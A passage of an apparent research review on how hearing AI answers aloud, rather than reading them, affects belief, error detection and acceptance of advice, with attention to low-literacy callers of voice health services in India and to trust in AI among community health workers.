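Unlike search results, a smart speaker also seems to be replying. Anderl, Klein, Utz and colleagues tried to separate the effects of sound and conversation. In two experiments, 1,222 people received the same information in one of three forms: a spoken answer from Alexa, a ChatGPT-style answer that appeared as if someone were typing it, or a static Wikipedia page. For half of the topics, the information contained factual errors or contradicted itself.

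In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate from flawed information when they listened to an answer than when they read the still page. In the first experiment, they did better with typed answers than with spoken ones, and about as well as with the still page. In the second, they did worse with typed answers than with the still page, and about as well as with spoken ones. Removing the brand names for half of the participants in the second experiment made no detectable difference, so the reputations of Alexa and Wikipedia probably do not explain the results.

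Anderl and colleagues also asked people about the experience after they had rated all the answers.

| Average rating (1 to 7), experiments 1 and 2 | Spoken | Typed out | Still page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding | 5.61, 5.45 | 5.95, 5.77 | 5.97, 5.90 |
| Sense of an intelligent being | 3.41, 3.26 | 3.72, 3.53 | 2.49, 2.56 |
| Enjoyment | 4.60, 4.32 | 4.96, 4.99 | 5.24, 4.53 |

People usually find a message more believable when it is easier to process. Listeners rated the spoken answers as more credible than the still page even though they found them harder to follow than either kind of text and no more enjoyable, so ease and enjoyment cannot explain the effect. A sense of dealing with an intelligent being could explain it, which would fit Nass's and Schroeder and Epley's accounts. But people got at least as strong a sense of this from the typed answer, so it does not explain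 why speech had an advantage over typing in the first experiment.

A conversational format can make false information more believable even without sound. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, people rated false health texts as more credible when they were presented as an AI conversation than as an article, and a discussion forum format had a similar effect. Trust built up through good advice may depend less on conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people either discussed questions with an AI advisor or got static hints. A record of helpful advice did not increase the persuasiveness of the conversations significantly more than that of the hints, which suggests that people may simply have learned how reliable the advice was.

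Voice assistants and recorded-message services such as Kilkari both use a voice, but only assistants reply to the listener. If conversation causes much of the effect, recorded messages should produce less misplaced belief than an assistant that says the same words in answer to a question.

### Adding a voice to text

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 adults in the United States read answers on a screen, and half of them also heard a synthetic female voice read the answers aloud. Each person clicked to ask 20 prewritten questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. They rated how accurate each answer was, how risky a wrong answer would be, and whether they would check the answer against other sources. At the end they rated the system as a whole.

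People who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like and its answers as more accurate. But they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, see less risk in relying on its answers, or report less desire to check them. A voice can therefore make people believe an answer more without increasing their trust in the system, and a survey whose only question is "Do you trust this assistant?" could miss this effect.

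The effect on accuracy ratings was small. The voice raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 20% on average, 30% for health questions and 10% for medication questions, based on the coefficients of the team's model. The margins of error in that model are probably too narrow, because they are much smaller than in the team's models of risk and checking for the same people (0.004 against 0.03 for the voice effect). With the wider margin, the average effect would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between topics would be less certain.

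The text stayed on the screen, so participants could reread anything they had heard, yet the voice still raised their ratings. Spoken answers are harder to check because they don't last, but that therefore cannot be the only reason people find them credible. Cohn and colleagues did not vary whether the answers were right, so their experiment does not show whether the voice made errors harder to spot.

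The team also varied whether the system called itself "I" or "the system", which had no effect on how human-like it seemed. Using "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but it made answers about careers seem less accurate and more risky. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" suggested an expert when the topic was medication and a personal opinion when it was careers.

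Age does not seem to change the effect of a voice. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from 1,485 of the same participants, aged 18 to 77. Participants aged 26 or under rated the system as less human-like and its answers as less accurate than older participants did. But hearing the voice raised both ratings by a similar amount in every age group.

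### Experiments that found no effect, or the opposite

*Is voice really persuasive?*, a 2022 paper by Carolin Ischen and colleagues, compared voice and text assistants in an experiment with 450 people. Participants found the text assistant more human-like, which was associated with a better opinion of the brand it recommended and a greater intention to buy. The researchers had expected the voice assistant to seem more human and therefore to be more persuasive. Using the voice assistant took more mental effort, which was associated with greater awareness that the assistant was trying to persuade them.

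This result is hard to reconcile with Cohn and colleagues' finding that a voice made a system seem more human. Everyone in Cohn's study could read the answers, whereas in this experiment the voice replaced the text. The answers also served different purposes. People expect a shopping recommendation to be a sales pitch, and may be more suspicious of it than of an answer about stroke symptoms.

Experiments on news have also had mixed results. Gaiser and Utz cite studies from 2000 and 2001 in which people judged written online news more favourably than audio or video, and others in which people found television news more credible than newspapers. In a 2021 study of messaging apps, Sundar and colleagues found that people judged video more credible than text or audio but found no difference between text and audio, which is relevant to rumours that spread as voice notes in India. *AI out-persuades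 expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites recent, larger studies in which video political messages were only slightly more persuasive than text. In its own experiments, AI was more persuasive than expert humans even though both used only text.

Few experiments have compared speech and text using a language model that answers live. In *Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 16 people asked GPT-4 health questions through a chat page, an Amazon Echo speaker and a simple robot. They trusted the answers significantly more in the chat than from the robot, but the difference between the chat and the speaker was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63). In interviews, most participants said they trusted text most because they were used to it, could look back at it and could compare one part with another. This experiment does not contradict Gaiser and Utz's, because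 an effect as small as the one they found would usually not show up with 16 people.

Tessitore and colleagues (2026) had people complete story-based tasks with ChatGPT by text or speech. Those who spoke with it reported greater general trust in technological systems (d = 0.59), but did not rate ChatGPT as more truthful or report fewer doubts about its accuracy. The questionnaire had nine items, and if the researchers tested each separately, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong (p = 0.019) about one time in six. The null result on truthfulness is closer to what Gaiser and Utz measured.

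Some people are also warier of voice technology. *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion* (Voorveld and Araujo), an experiment with 180 people, found that those who got a spoken recommendation from a smart speaker worried most about security. *Text vs. Voice* (Iglesias and Packard, 2023) found that people would rather disclose information to a human by voice but to an AI by text, because text seemed the authentic way for a machine to communicate. People who have never typed to a machine may not see text that way.

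A conversation can make gaps easier to notice. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people deciding whether to eat at a restaurant were more likely to mention a missing hygiene grade when it was left out of a conversation than when it was left out of a written listing. They were even more likely to mention it when the conversation included a pause. Gaiser and Utz's listeners did not seem to miss an absent source, but their recordings contained no sign that anything had been left out.

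### Which voice

If a voice makes an answer more believable by drawing attention to the speaker, the speaker's accent should matter. Lev-Ari and Keysar found in 2010 that Americans rated trivia, such as the claim that a giraffe can go without water longer than a camel, as less true when the speaker had a foreign accent. They attributed this to the extra effort of understanding the speaker. Later experiments did not consistently find the effect. In a 2021 study by Wetzel and colleagues, for example, Swiss French listeners judged statements about equally true in Swiss, Quebec, German and Finnish accents.

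Cohn and colleagues summarise a 2018 experiment by Torre and colleagues in which participants invested more money with a system that had a prestigious standard southern British accent than with systems that had regional accents, such as Liverpool or Birmingham. They did so only when the system gave them good returns, so the accent did not make up for bad results.

A voice service in Bihar has to choose between a synthetic voice that sounds like an educated city dweller and one that sounds like someone from the caller's district. The accent studies do not show which would mislead callers more, because an unfamiliar city accent might sound authoritative but also be harder to follow.

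In an experiment that the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) describes, 401 participants heard a voice assistant give misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines in either an extroverted or an introverted voice. Of the 108 unvaccinated participants, 41 said afterwards that they would get vaccinated. These included 25 people who had heard a voice that matched their personality, which was half of the unvaccinated people with a matching voice. The figures imply a rate of about 28% among the rest. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to believe a voice like their own more readily. They think that people listened more carefully to a similar voice and so noticed that it was trying to persuade them. The numbers are small, and Sundar, who worked on the study, said that others should replicate it before anyone applies it.

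An assistant's wording can also make it seem human. In *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism*, patients rated health assistants that used human-like wording as more human-like than those that used machine-like wording (4.83 against 3.76). In *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (LSE, 2025), Anuschka Schmitt of the London School of Economics argues from a review of research that the more natural a voice sounds, the more people overestimate what the system can do. One remedy Schmitt raises is for the system to remind people that they are talking to a machine.

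Telling people that they are listening to AI might not make them more careful. In *Voices of Authority?!* (2026), 60 people listened to the same AI-generated educational podcast. Those who knew that AI had made it felt less need to check its facts than those who did not know, and tended to rate its hosts as more knowledgeable. The experiment was small, but its results fit the idea that people defer to machines as authorities.

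### Who took part

Nearly all of this evidence comes from literate adults in Germany, the United States and other rich countries. Many signed up through online research panels, and they read the instructions and rating scales on a screen. Their ratings measure how much credibility a voice adds compared with text. The mother in Bihar cannot make that comparison because she cannot read the text. Her alternative to the assistant is to ask someone, such as her mother-in-law, a community health worker or a man at the medicine shop. None of these experiments tested whether a synthetic voice is more believable than the voices of people like these.

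Most of the larger experiments also used scripted answers. Gaiser and Utz, like Anderl and colleagues, played or displayed prepared text, and Cohn and colleagues paired prewritten questions with prewritten answers, so no question was misheard. On a real phone line, an assistant that answers a question about wheat with advice about villages may lose credibility within seconds, which could protect the caller. She gets no such warning when a fluent answer to the right question contains a wrong dose, and scripted experiments reproduce this kind of error best.

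## Why a heard answer is harder to check

If the assistant tells the mother in Bihar to give too much syrup, she can catch the mistake only by remembering the instruction and comparing it with something she already knows or can find out. Speech makes this harder, and it also makes it harder to find out where the advice came from or go back to it the next morning. In experiments with literate adults, listeners missed more errors than readers on some tasks and followed recommendations more readily on others, though most of the tasks involved riddles, gadgets or groceries rather than medicine.

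### What a listener loses

Readers can slow down at a number or reread the line about danger signs, but a listener hears each word once, at the speaker's speed. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) cite research on learning which found that people tend to remember less of what they hear than of what they read, and that some gain less from hearing a passage again than from rereading it. Listeners also begin to lose concentration after a while, which one study put at between 30 seconds and two minutes. González and colleagues expect this limit to be much lower for someone using a voice assistant amid distractions.

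A heard answer is also harder to compare with others. A web search shows a page of links that may disagree with one another, whereas an assistant usually gives one answer. *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* (2024) describes this change and lists low-literacy communities among the people whom spoken search could serve. Spoken search would give them information they could not otherwise get, but without other results that might contradict it. If an assistant read out several results instead, listeners might favour the first and last ones, according to work reviewed in *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022).

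*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compares four ways a text assistant can show its sources: a list that opens on a click, cards that pop up under the cursor, a list at the foot of the answer and a sidebar that stays in view. A reader can ignore any of these until a claim looks doubtful. A spoken source takes several seconds whether or not the listener wants it, which gives designers a reason to leave it out. Even a listener who catches the name of a source cannot tap it to see what it says.

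After the call, the mother has only her memory of the answer, and anyone she consults will hear her version of it. If she calls again and the answer seems different, she can't tell whether the assistant has changed its advice or she has misremembered the first answer. A recorded-message service avoids this problem.

### Trick questions, heard and read

Geipel and Keysar, in *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, ran five experiments with 1,243 people to test whether hearing a problem changes how people think about it. Most of the problems had a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In one riddle, a runner overtakes the person in second place, and people have to say what place the runner is in now. Many say first, but the answer is second. In one experiment, people solved 35% of such riddles when they read them and 25% when they heard them. On easier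 riddles without a tempting wrong answer, both groups got nearly nine in ten right.

Another experiment tested whether people notice faulty questions, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most people answer two, although the ark was Noah's. Eighty-nine people were warned that some questions were faulty, then answered 30 trivia questions, reading half and hearing the other half. They spotted 53% of the faulty questions when reading and 43% when listening. They wrongly flagged 3% of the valid questions when reading and 4% when listening.

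These figures give a d′ of about 2.0 for reading and 1.6 for listening, which suggests that speech made people worse at telling faulty questions from sound ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people rarely flagged a sound question. If listeners had the same d′ as readers and were only more accepting, they would have flagged about 2% of the sound questions instead of 4%, a difference of a handful of answers.

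The gap also appeared only among people who heard their first batch of questions and read the second. Geipel and Keysar suggest that reading first put people in an analytic frame of mind that carried over to the spoken questions. Practice would produce the same pattern if people got better at spotting faults as they went, because it would widen the gap for those who read second and hide it for those who listened second.

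The most informative experiment tested whether the problem is only that listeners can't go back over speech. One group heard the riddles, one read them normally, and one read them a phrase at a time on successive screens, without being able to return to earlier ones.

| Share of riddles solved | Tempting wrong answer | No tempting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heard | 37% | 87% |
| Read in phrases, no rereading | 47% | 88% |
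| Read normally | 54% | 90% |

Losing the chance to reread cost people about 7 percentage points, and a gap of 10 points remained between the phrase-by-phrase readers and the listeners. Geipel and Keysar conclude that speech itself invites intuitive answers. Children pick up speech without lessons and use it in casual settings, whereas they learn to read through years of effort and use it for school, work and official documents. (This leaves open what the theory predicts for adults who never learned to read.)

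The phrase-by-phrase readers still had one advantage over the listeners, which may matter: they pressed a button to bring up each phrase, so they could set their own pace. OurFutures Institute's *Why we use combined text and audio in our programs* summarises research in which people understood more when they read at their own pace than when they listened, but not when they read at a pace set by someone else. Geipel and Keysar respond to such arguments by pointing out that listeners did as well as readers on the easy riddles, but those riddles were so easy that a small loss of understanding might not have shown up.

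They also ran a version in Beijing with 389 native Mandarin speakers, so the result does not depend on English or on an alphabet. Participants scored 26 percentage points lower on tempting problems than on ordinary ones when they listened, and 15 points lower when they read.

In the final experiment, which comes closest to what a voice assistant might do, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. For example, all living things need water, and roses need water, so roses are living things. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because the statements leave open that some non-living things also need water. Readers judged 60% of these arguments correctly and listeners 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it still bears on medical advice, where a believable conclusion can hide a bad argument. For example, a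 listener might accept that a child needs antibiotics because the child has a fever, fever comes from infection, and antibiotics treat infection. But many childhood fevers come from viruses, which antibiotics do not treat.

Geipel and Keysar deliberately chose problems that all set intuition against the right answer. Outside the laboratory, intuition is often right. An experienced grandmother may sense at once that a limp, quiet child is in danger, and listening could protect the child if it leads her to trust that feeling over the assistant's reassuring answer.

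### Risks, benefits and numbers

Advice usually involves both benefits and risks. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modality Influences Risk Perception*, tested whether speech changes how people weigh the two. In three experiments, 984 people in the United States read or heard short descriptions of the advantages and disadvantages of new technologies, including a flu drug and vaccine strips. They then rated each technology's risk and benefit from 1 to 9.

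| Average benefit rating minus average risk rating | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, new technologies | 1.62 | 2.37 |
| Experiment 2, new technologies | 1.50 | 2.03 |
| Experiment 3, new technologies | 0.30 | 1.28 |
| Experiment 3, familiar technologies | 0.06 | 0.07 |

In every experiment, people judged the benefits of new technologies to outweigh the risks by more when they heard about them than when they read about them. Speech made no difference for the familiar technologies, nuclear energy, genetically modified food and pesticides. Geipel and colleagues attributed the effect partly to feelings, because listeners also liked the new technologies more, and people who like something tend to see it as both safer and more useful. They also found that listeners felt less involved in the task than readers. Disadvantages may take more attention to absorb than advantages, so a listener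 whose mind wanders could miss more of them.

The risk would then be greatest when the advice is about something the listener has no opinion on yet. A mother who has given paracetamol for years would probably judge a spoken answer about it much as she would a written one, but a spoken answer might make her too favourable to a drug she had never heard of. The experiments show that listeners were more favourable, but not that they were wrong, because nobody knows the correct risk rating for vaccine strips.

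Speech does not always make people more favourable. *Hearing the Bad, Reading the Good* reports three experiments in which 4,589 people read or heard news that presented different sides of an issue. Listeners came away with simpler, more negative versions, which they passed on to others. The paper's explanation is that listening takes more mental effort. Both sets of results could occur because people remember the gist of a spoken message but lose the detail, if the gist is positive for a gadget and negative for a news story.

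In *Splurging with Alexa*, Park, Han and Sela (2026) found that people remember prices less well when they hear them than when they read them. In one of their eleven studies, 234 students considered buying a standard box of chocolates for $20.99 or a luxury box for $34.99. Of those who heard the offer from Alexa, 51.5% chose the luxury box, compared with 35.0% of those who read it on a web page. Everyone then answered multiple-choice questions about the prices and flavours. Readers got an average of 2.47 price questions right and listeners 1.35, but both groups averaged 1.51 on the flavour questions.

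Hearing the information instead of reading it hurt people's memory for the numbers but not for the selling points. These studies did not test medical advice, but if it works the same way, the mother would remember "this will bring the fever down" better than "no more than four doses in a day", although she needs the dose limit to keep the child safe. The result is a little surprising, because Geipel and Keysar cite older research in which people remembered short strings of digits better when they heard them than when they read them. The findings may differ because remembering a number for a few seconds is easier than remembering which of several numbers belonged to which product.

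Another of the studies compared a voicebot with a text chatbot that used the same script. With the voicebot, 51.9% of people paid extra for fast delivery, compared with 23.8% with the chatbot and 23.2% on an ordinary web page. In this study, the difference came from the sound rather than the conversational format.

A live human voice did not have the same effect. Park and colleagues had research assistants in a small call centre read the voicebot's script to customers over an audio call. Among customers who used the voicebot, 62.9% paid extra for fast delivery, compared with 39.5% of those who spoke to a person. Only 115 people took part, but a larger repeat with Alexa gave a similar result (45.3% against 19.6%). Park and colleagues think people find voicebots more tiring because they expect to be misunderstood, and relax with a person who can slow down or repeat things.

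If Park and colleagues are right, a mother would find it easier to weigh advice from a person on a hotline than the same words from a machine. They tested systems with fixed scripts, so the gap may narrow as assistants become easier to talk to. Practice alone may not close it, because people with more experience of voicebots showed a stronger effect in one of the team's studies.

### Following a recommendation

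*The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, 2023) reports five online experiments with 6,103 adults. People were more likely to follow a recommendation when they heard it than when they read it, whether the choice was hypothetical or had real consequences. The effect was about the same for a human voice and an automated one.

In earlier experiments, described in *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, the same researchers tested whether a voice persuades by seeming human. They gave 724 people recommendations that were spoken, typed or handwritten. People followed the spoken ones more often than the handwritten ones, although they thought the handwritten ones came from a more human source.

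Mariadassou and colleagues attribute the effect partly to urgency, because speech is gone as soon as it is spoken and people feel some pressure to decide before they lose the information. To test this, the researchers showed some participants a written recommendation in which each word disappeared shortly after it appeared. Those participants were just as likely to follow it as people who heard it (Reese, 2023, *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen*).

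Geipel and Keysar's vanishing text closed less than half of the gap between listeners and readers. The two results are compatible if pace is part of the cause. Words that disappear automatically hurry a reader as speech hurries a listener, but phrases that the reader advances by pressing a button do not. This is only a guess, because the tasks were so different. If it is right, an assistant that paused after each instruction and waited for the caller would be easier to check than one that spoke straight through.

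The effect on recommendations was small, and it may not last. The messages were short and were about things like brownies, blenders and beer, and people chose straight after hearing them. Levav, the senior member of the team, told Reese that advice should have less influence once it is no longer fresh. A farmer who asks which variety to sow next week has time to talk to neighbours. The mother with a feverish child at night is much more like the people in the experiments, because she has to decide now.

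One of the early experiments also bears on the credibility ratings in the previous section. In it, 592 people either heard or read news headlines about bad events in various places. Those who heard the headlines found the places less appealing to visit than those who read them, but they did not believe the headlines any more strongly. Speech can therefore change how people respond to information without changing how believable they say it is.

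### Taking the recommended item, or not choosing

A listener may also follow a recommendation because the alternatives are hard to tell apart. In *Not-so Easy Listening*, Munz and Morwitz report fifteen voice-shopping experiments in which listeners had more trouble than readers distinguishing the options. Listeners chose the recommended item more often, but they also put off choosing more often.

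Simple deference to the voice would explain why some of these listeners bought what it recommended, but not why others backed out. Both responses are ways of coping with a comparison that has become too hard, and neither depends on whether the recommendation is good. In medicine, backing out is not necessarily the safe choice. A farmer who waits a day before spraying may lose nothing, but a mother who waits a day because she could not follow the instructions may miss the hours when treatment would have worked.

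Munz (2026) lists a newer version of the research as a working paper with more than 4,000 participants. Munz's *When a Voice Guides Our Choice* describes one experiment in which people read or heard whether a multivitamin's ingredients met recommended levels or fell short. Readers quickly saw whether the vitamin was better or worse than it should have been. Listeners struggled to keep the details straight, and they rated good vitamins lower and bad ones higher than readers did.

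In another of the experiments, people reordered snack bars that were out of stock and were offered a clearly better substitute, with larger bars, better nutrition and higher customer ratings. Most readers accepted it, but listeners were significantly less likely to. In a follow-up test, listeners did better when the offer included an explicit comparison, such as how many more grams of protein the new product had, which supports the view that memory was the obstacle.

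Park and colleagues' listeners accepted more upgrades, while Munz's listeners turned down a better product. Both results make sense if speech mainly weakens the effect of information that people have to compare. Comparing prices gave people a reason to refuse the upgrade in the chocolate study, while comparing sizes and scores gave them a reason to choose the better product in the snack bar study. Speech therefore need not make people more compliant overall. It favours whichever side has an argument that listeners can grasp without comparing anything, and a person or language model writing bad advice may well use a simple claim to support the wrong side.

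Rejecting advice doesn't mean that someone has checked it well. In the used-car study, Mishra and colleagues found that people rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. When most advice is correct, as it was in that study, people who reject more of it without judging it better will mostly reject correct advice.

### Poorer judgment or readier acceptance

An experiment can show that speech makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones only if it includes both. The experiments on beer recommendations and delivery upgrades had no wrong options, so they show only that people accept spoken suggestions more readily, and Geipel and colleagues' work on risk shows only a more favourable attitude. The evidence that speech makes people worse at telling right from wrong comes from the experiments with faulty questions, riddles and multivitamins, and from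 Gaiser and Utz's study, in which listeners were less sensitive to false answers.

González and colleagues came closest to testing it with a machine's advice. They hired 75 online workers for each of seven groups and gave every worker 40 factual questions with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for rejecting an answer. Some groups also read or heard evidence from Wikipedia, either one sentence or a full paragraph.

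On a screen, a full paragraph of evidence helped people most. Read aloud, the same paragraph took 30 to 40 seconds and was significantly less useful, and a single sentence of about 15 seconds worked better. Listeners had the same evidence as readers but could do less with it, so they were worse at checking answers, not just more willing to accept them. However, the single sentences often misled people into accepting wrong answers.

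No participants in the experiment read the answers without evidence. The results therefore show that listeners make poorer use of long explanations than readers do, but not that they are worse at judging a short answer by itself, which is what most callers get.

In the master's thesis *Language Modality and Decision Making*, 400 people read or heard four scenarios and chose between options that appealed to reason or to emotion. Hearing the scenarios did not detectably change their choices. The thesis tested people's preferences, not whether they noticed errors, so it is stronger evidence against the broad claim that listening makes people less rational than against the narrower claim that listeners miss mistakes.

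The effect could be weaker or stronger for medical advice than in these tasks. The mother has far more at stake than an online worker, so she may listen more carefully and ask the assistant to repeat itself. Real stakes did not remove the effect in the recommendation experiments, but those stakes were small. But she also has to cope with a poor line, a crying child and several instructions at once, whereas the people in the experiments mostly sat at a computer and dealt with a few sentences at a time.

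How much speech weakens a listener's checking also depends on what she already knows. To notice the error in a question about how many animals Moses took on the ark, she must know that it was Noah's ark. Likewise, a mother who knows the usual dose of a syrup could miss an error in speech that she would have caught with time to think. If she doesn't know the dose, she could not have caught the error in any form. What matters then is how readily she accepts the answer and whether she can ask someone before giving the first spoonful.

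## How limited literacy changes trust and checking

The experiments that found better results with text tested people who read easily. For the mother in Bihar, whether a voice assistant makes her child safer depends on which relative, neighbour or shopkeeper it replaces, if any, and on how well she can judge its advice.

### What to compare a spoken answer with

In Gaiser and Utz's study, listeners rated false answers about 0.3 points higher than readers did on a seven-point scale. That is roughly how much worse a fluent reader judges false answers when using a smart speaker instead of a search engine. The comparison doesn't fit people whose limited literacy already kept them from using a search engine.

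A woman who cannot read needs someone, such as a son or a neighbour, to read her text messages aloud. She can ask a second person to read a message again the next morning, which she cannot do with a phone call. But whoever reads it may skip a line or add an opinion, and she may not want a neighbour to know that she asked about contraception.

To find out whether a service helps a caller, researchers would have to compare it with what she would do without it. Suppose callers ask 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a leftover syrup is safe for a two-year-old. The assistant is right about 900 of them, and the callers' mothers-in-law are right about 700. Callers who always follow the assistant accept all of its wrong answers, so their over-reliance is 100%, the worst possible score. Yet they make 100 bad decisions, compared with 300 if they had followed their mothers-in-law.

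Whether asking both helps depends on what callers do when the answers differ. If the two advisers make their mistakes independently, they agree on 660 of the 1,000 questions and are both wrong on 30 of those. They disagree on the other 340. A caller who always sides with the same adviser does no better than by asking that adviser alone. A caller who sees a health worker whenever the answers differ, and gets the right answer there, cuts the bad decisions to 30. This requires 340 visits, 270 of them about questions that the assistant had got right.

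These numbers are invented. In an emergency, the mother-in-law may be right more often than the assistant, because she can see that the child's eyes are sunken, while the assistant has only what the caller mentions. Their mistakes may also not be independent, for example if the assistant and the family both attribute a fever to teething.

### Which checks she loses

Someone who can read and doubts a dose given by a voice assistant can check the label on the bottle. Paracetamol syrup comes in more than one strength, so a dose in millilitres that is right for one bottle can be twice the right dose for another. If a mother cannot read the label and the assistant cannot see which bottle she has, neither can detect that the dose is wrong.

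A mother with limited literacy also can't easily use leaflets, her child's vaccination card or the web to check what a voice assistant tells her. Losing the web may matter least, because in *The Decision to Verify*, people who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate than those who opened fewer.

A person with limited literacy can still draw on her own experience, the people she can ask, and her memory of who has been right before. *Situating Asynchronous Voice in Rural Africa* (Bidwell and Siya, 2013) describes how people use these in Mankosi, a community of twelve villages on South Africa's Eastern Cape coast, where about 40% of adults do not read and write. Up to 70 people attend a weekly meeting that often lasts three hours. Each speaker stands, nobody interrupts, and the headman usually listens until the end before saying how the community will resolve an issue or take it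 further. Anyone who makes a doubtful claim there does so in front of dozens of people who know the land, the families and the speaker.

In Mankosi, it is also hard to hold people to what they have said. A secretary writes minutes of the meetings but does not circulate them, and villagers accuse their leaders of "forgetfulness". Bidwell and Siya gave the villages a shared tablet for recording and replaying speech. Over ten months, elders who could not read used it to record meetings, and the leaders themselves said that recordings would "stop people lying". A mother who phones for advice can hear it again only by calling back, which costs money unless the line is free. At the time of the study, a typical week's airtime budget in Mankosi bought about four minutes of talk at basic rates.

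Some people find it harder than others to ask someone else. Bidwell and Siya cite a phone forum for Tanzanian farmers in which women were less able than men to take part. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), who studied health workers in Rajasthan, India, note that a woman who wants to be sterilised may hesitate without the support of her husband or mother-in-law. A woman who has to obey her mother-in-law cannot easily ask her for a second opinion, so a private answer from a machine may be worth having even if it is sometimes wrong.

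### Whether people who do not read reason differently

Designers of voice services have often assumed that people with limited literacy think differently from readers. Much of their guidance goes back to Walter Ong, who argued in *Orality and Literacy* (1982) that writing changes thought. Ong claimed that readers come to treat words as objects separate from their sounds, and that this changes how they remember, sort and explain things. In his account, people in a culture without writing know only what they can recall, so they rely on rhythm, repetition, proverbs and stories. *Orality-Grounded HCID* (Sherwani et al., 2009) builds on Ong's work and urges designers to learn how oral communities build and pass on knowledge.

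On Ong's account, people who do not read might be poor at testing the logic of an argument. He drew on the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Central Asian villagers in the early 1930s. Luria told them that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears are there. One villager replied that he had once seen a black bear and did not talk about things he had not seen.

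Luria took this as a failure to reason from the statements given. As a response to advice, it looks more like caution, because the man refused to reason from a stranger's claim that he could not check. It would be hard to mislead a listener like him by saying that experts agree, but he might also ignore a correct warning about a danger he had never encountered.

People usually learn to read at school, so it is hard to tell whether literacy or schooling changes how they reason. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai people of Liberia, some of whom learn a local script outside school. Bidwell and Siya summarise this and related work as showing that each kind of learning had narrow effects. Reading the Qur'an improved some kinds of memory, knowing the Liberian script made people better at telling speech sounds apart, and schooling changed how people explained their reasoning. African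 oral literature also has abstract and complex structures. Bidwell and Siya conclude that literacy alone does not cause great shifts in thinking, and they criticise design guidelines that list what "oral users" lack.

This makes it risky to apply Geipel and Keysar's results to the mother in Bihar. They think listeners fall for trick questions because people associate reading, but not listening, with careful thought. An adult who never learned to read has no habit of careful reading to lose when she listens, and she has decades of practice at judging speech. She could do better or worse than their listeners.

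### Faith in machines

*Because AI is 100% right and safe* (Kapania, Siy and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the most cited evidence that Indians defer to AI. The study included interviews with 32 people and a survey of 459, in which 79.2% of respondents indicated that they accept decisions made by AI. The researchers concluded that AI had a kind of authority, meaning that it could influence what people did without good evidence of its abilities.

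They found four attitudes that made people vulnerable: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. With a phone assistant, faith would lead a caller to expect the right answer, and gratitude would make her reluctant to question the only service that answered her call. Forgiveness and self-blame may do more lasting harm. People normally learn how far to rely on a machine from its mistakes, and a caller who excuses the mistakes, or thinks she asked badly, learns less from them.

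The 79.2% figure covers Indian users in general and predates ChatGPT, so it does not show whether people with limited literacy accept AI more readily than others. It also measures general acceptance, which was sensible if most of the decisions people had in mind were good. It does not measure how often people would follow a bad one.

Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 community health workers in Uttar Pradesh, India, for *It cannot do all of my work*. Most community health workers in India are ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists), local women who get a few weeks of training and then visit households, give advice and refer people to clinics. All 21 said they knew nothing about AI. Each had watched a short video in which an ASHA points a phone at a sick baby and an app diagnoses pneumonia. The script mentioned that the app sometimes makes mistakes.

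Even so, 17 of the 21 said they would trust it. One said, "The app is a machine, hence it is trustworthy." Some assumed that an app that recognised pneumonia would recognise other illnesses too, and participants mentioned cancer, coronavirus and pregnancy problems. When the interviewers asked what they would do if the app contradicted their own diagnosis, six said they would go with the app.

Later papers have summarised this as health workers thinking AI infallible, which goes too far. The other 15 did not say they would defer, and the ASHAs generally expected to notice when the app was wrong. They usually planned to run it again until it gave the diagnosis they believed. This protects a patient when the ASHA is right, but when she is wrong it removes any help the app could have given. Nobody in the study had used such an app, so they were all predicting their own behaviour.

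Nineteen of the ASHAs also predicted that patients would trust the ASHA more than the app. That is reassuring only if the ASHA judges independently of the app. Several said that families often doubted their diagnoses and that the app's result would help convince them. One said that the ASHAs would have to trust the app themselves before they could make villagers trust it. Three would not tell patients when the app broke down or disagreed with the ASHA, and one of the three planned to say she felt ill and would come back later.

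The mother in Bihar could therefore check the assistant's answer with the person she trusts most, and that person could just be repeating what the assistant said. In the earlier example, two advisers who made mistakes independently were both wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions. If the second adviser repeats the assistant, both are wrong on 100. They also never disagree, so the caller gets no warning.

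Explaining a machine's predictions to health workers may not restore their independent judgment. In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues had ASHAs try a prototype that predicted jaundice in newborns and explained its predictions. Sehgal and colleagues report that even simple visual explanations led to widespread misreading.

### Advice from a colleague or from the government

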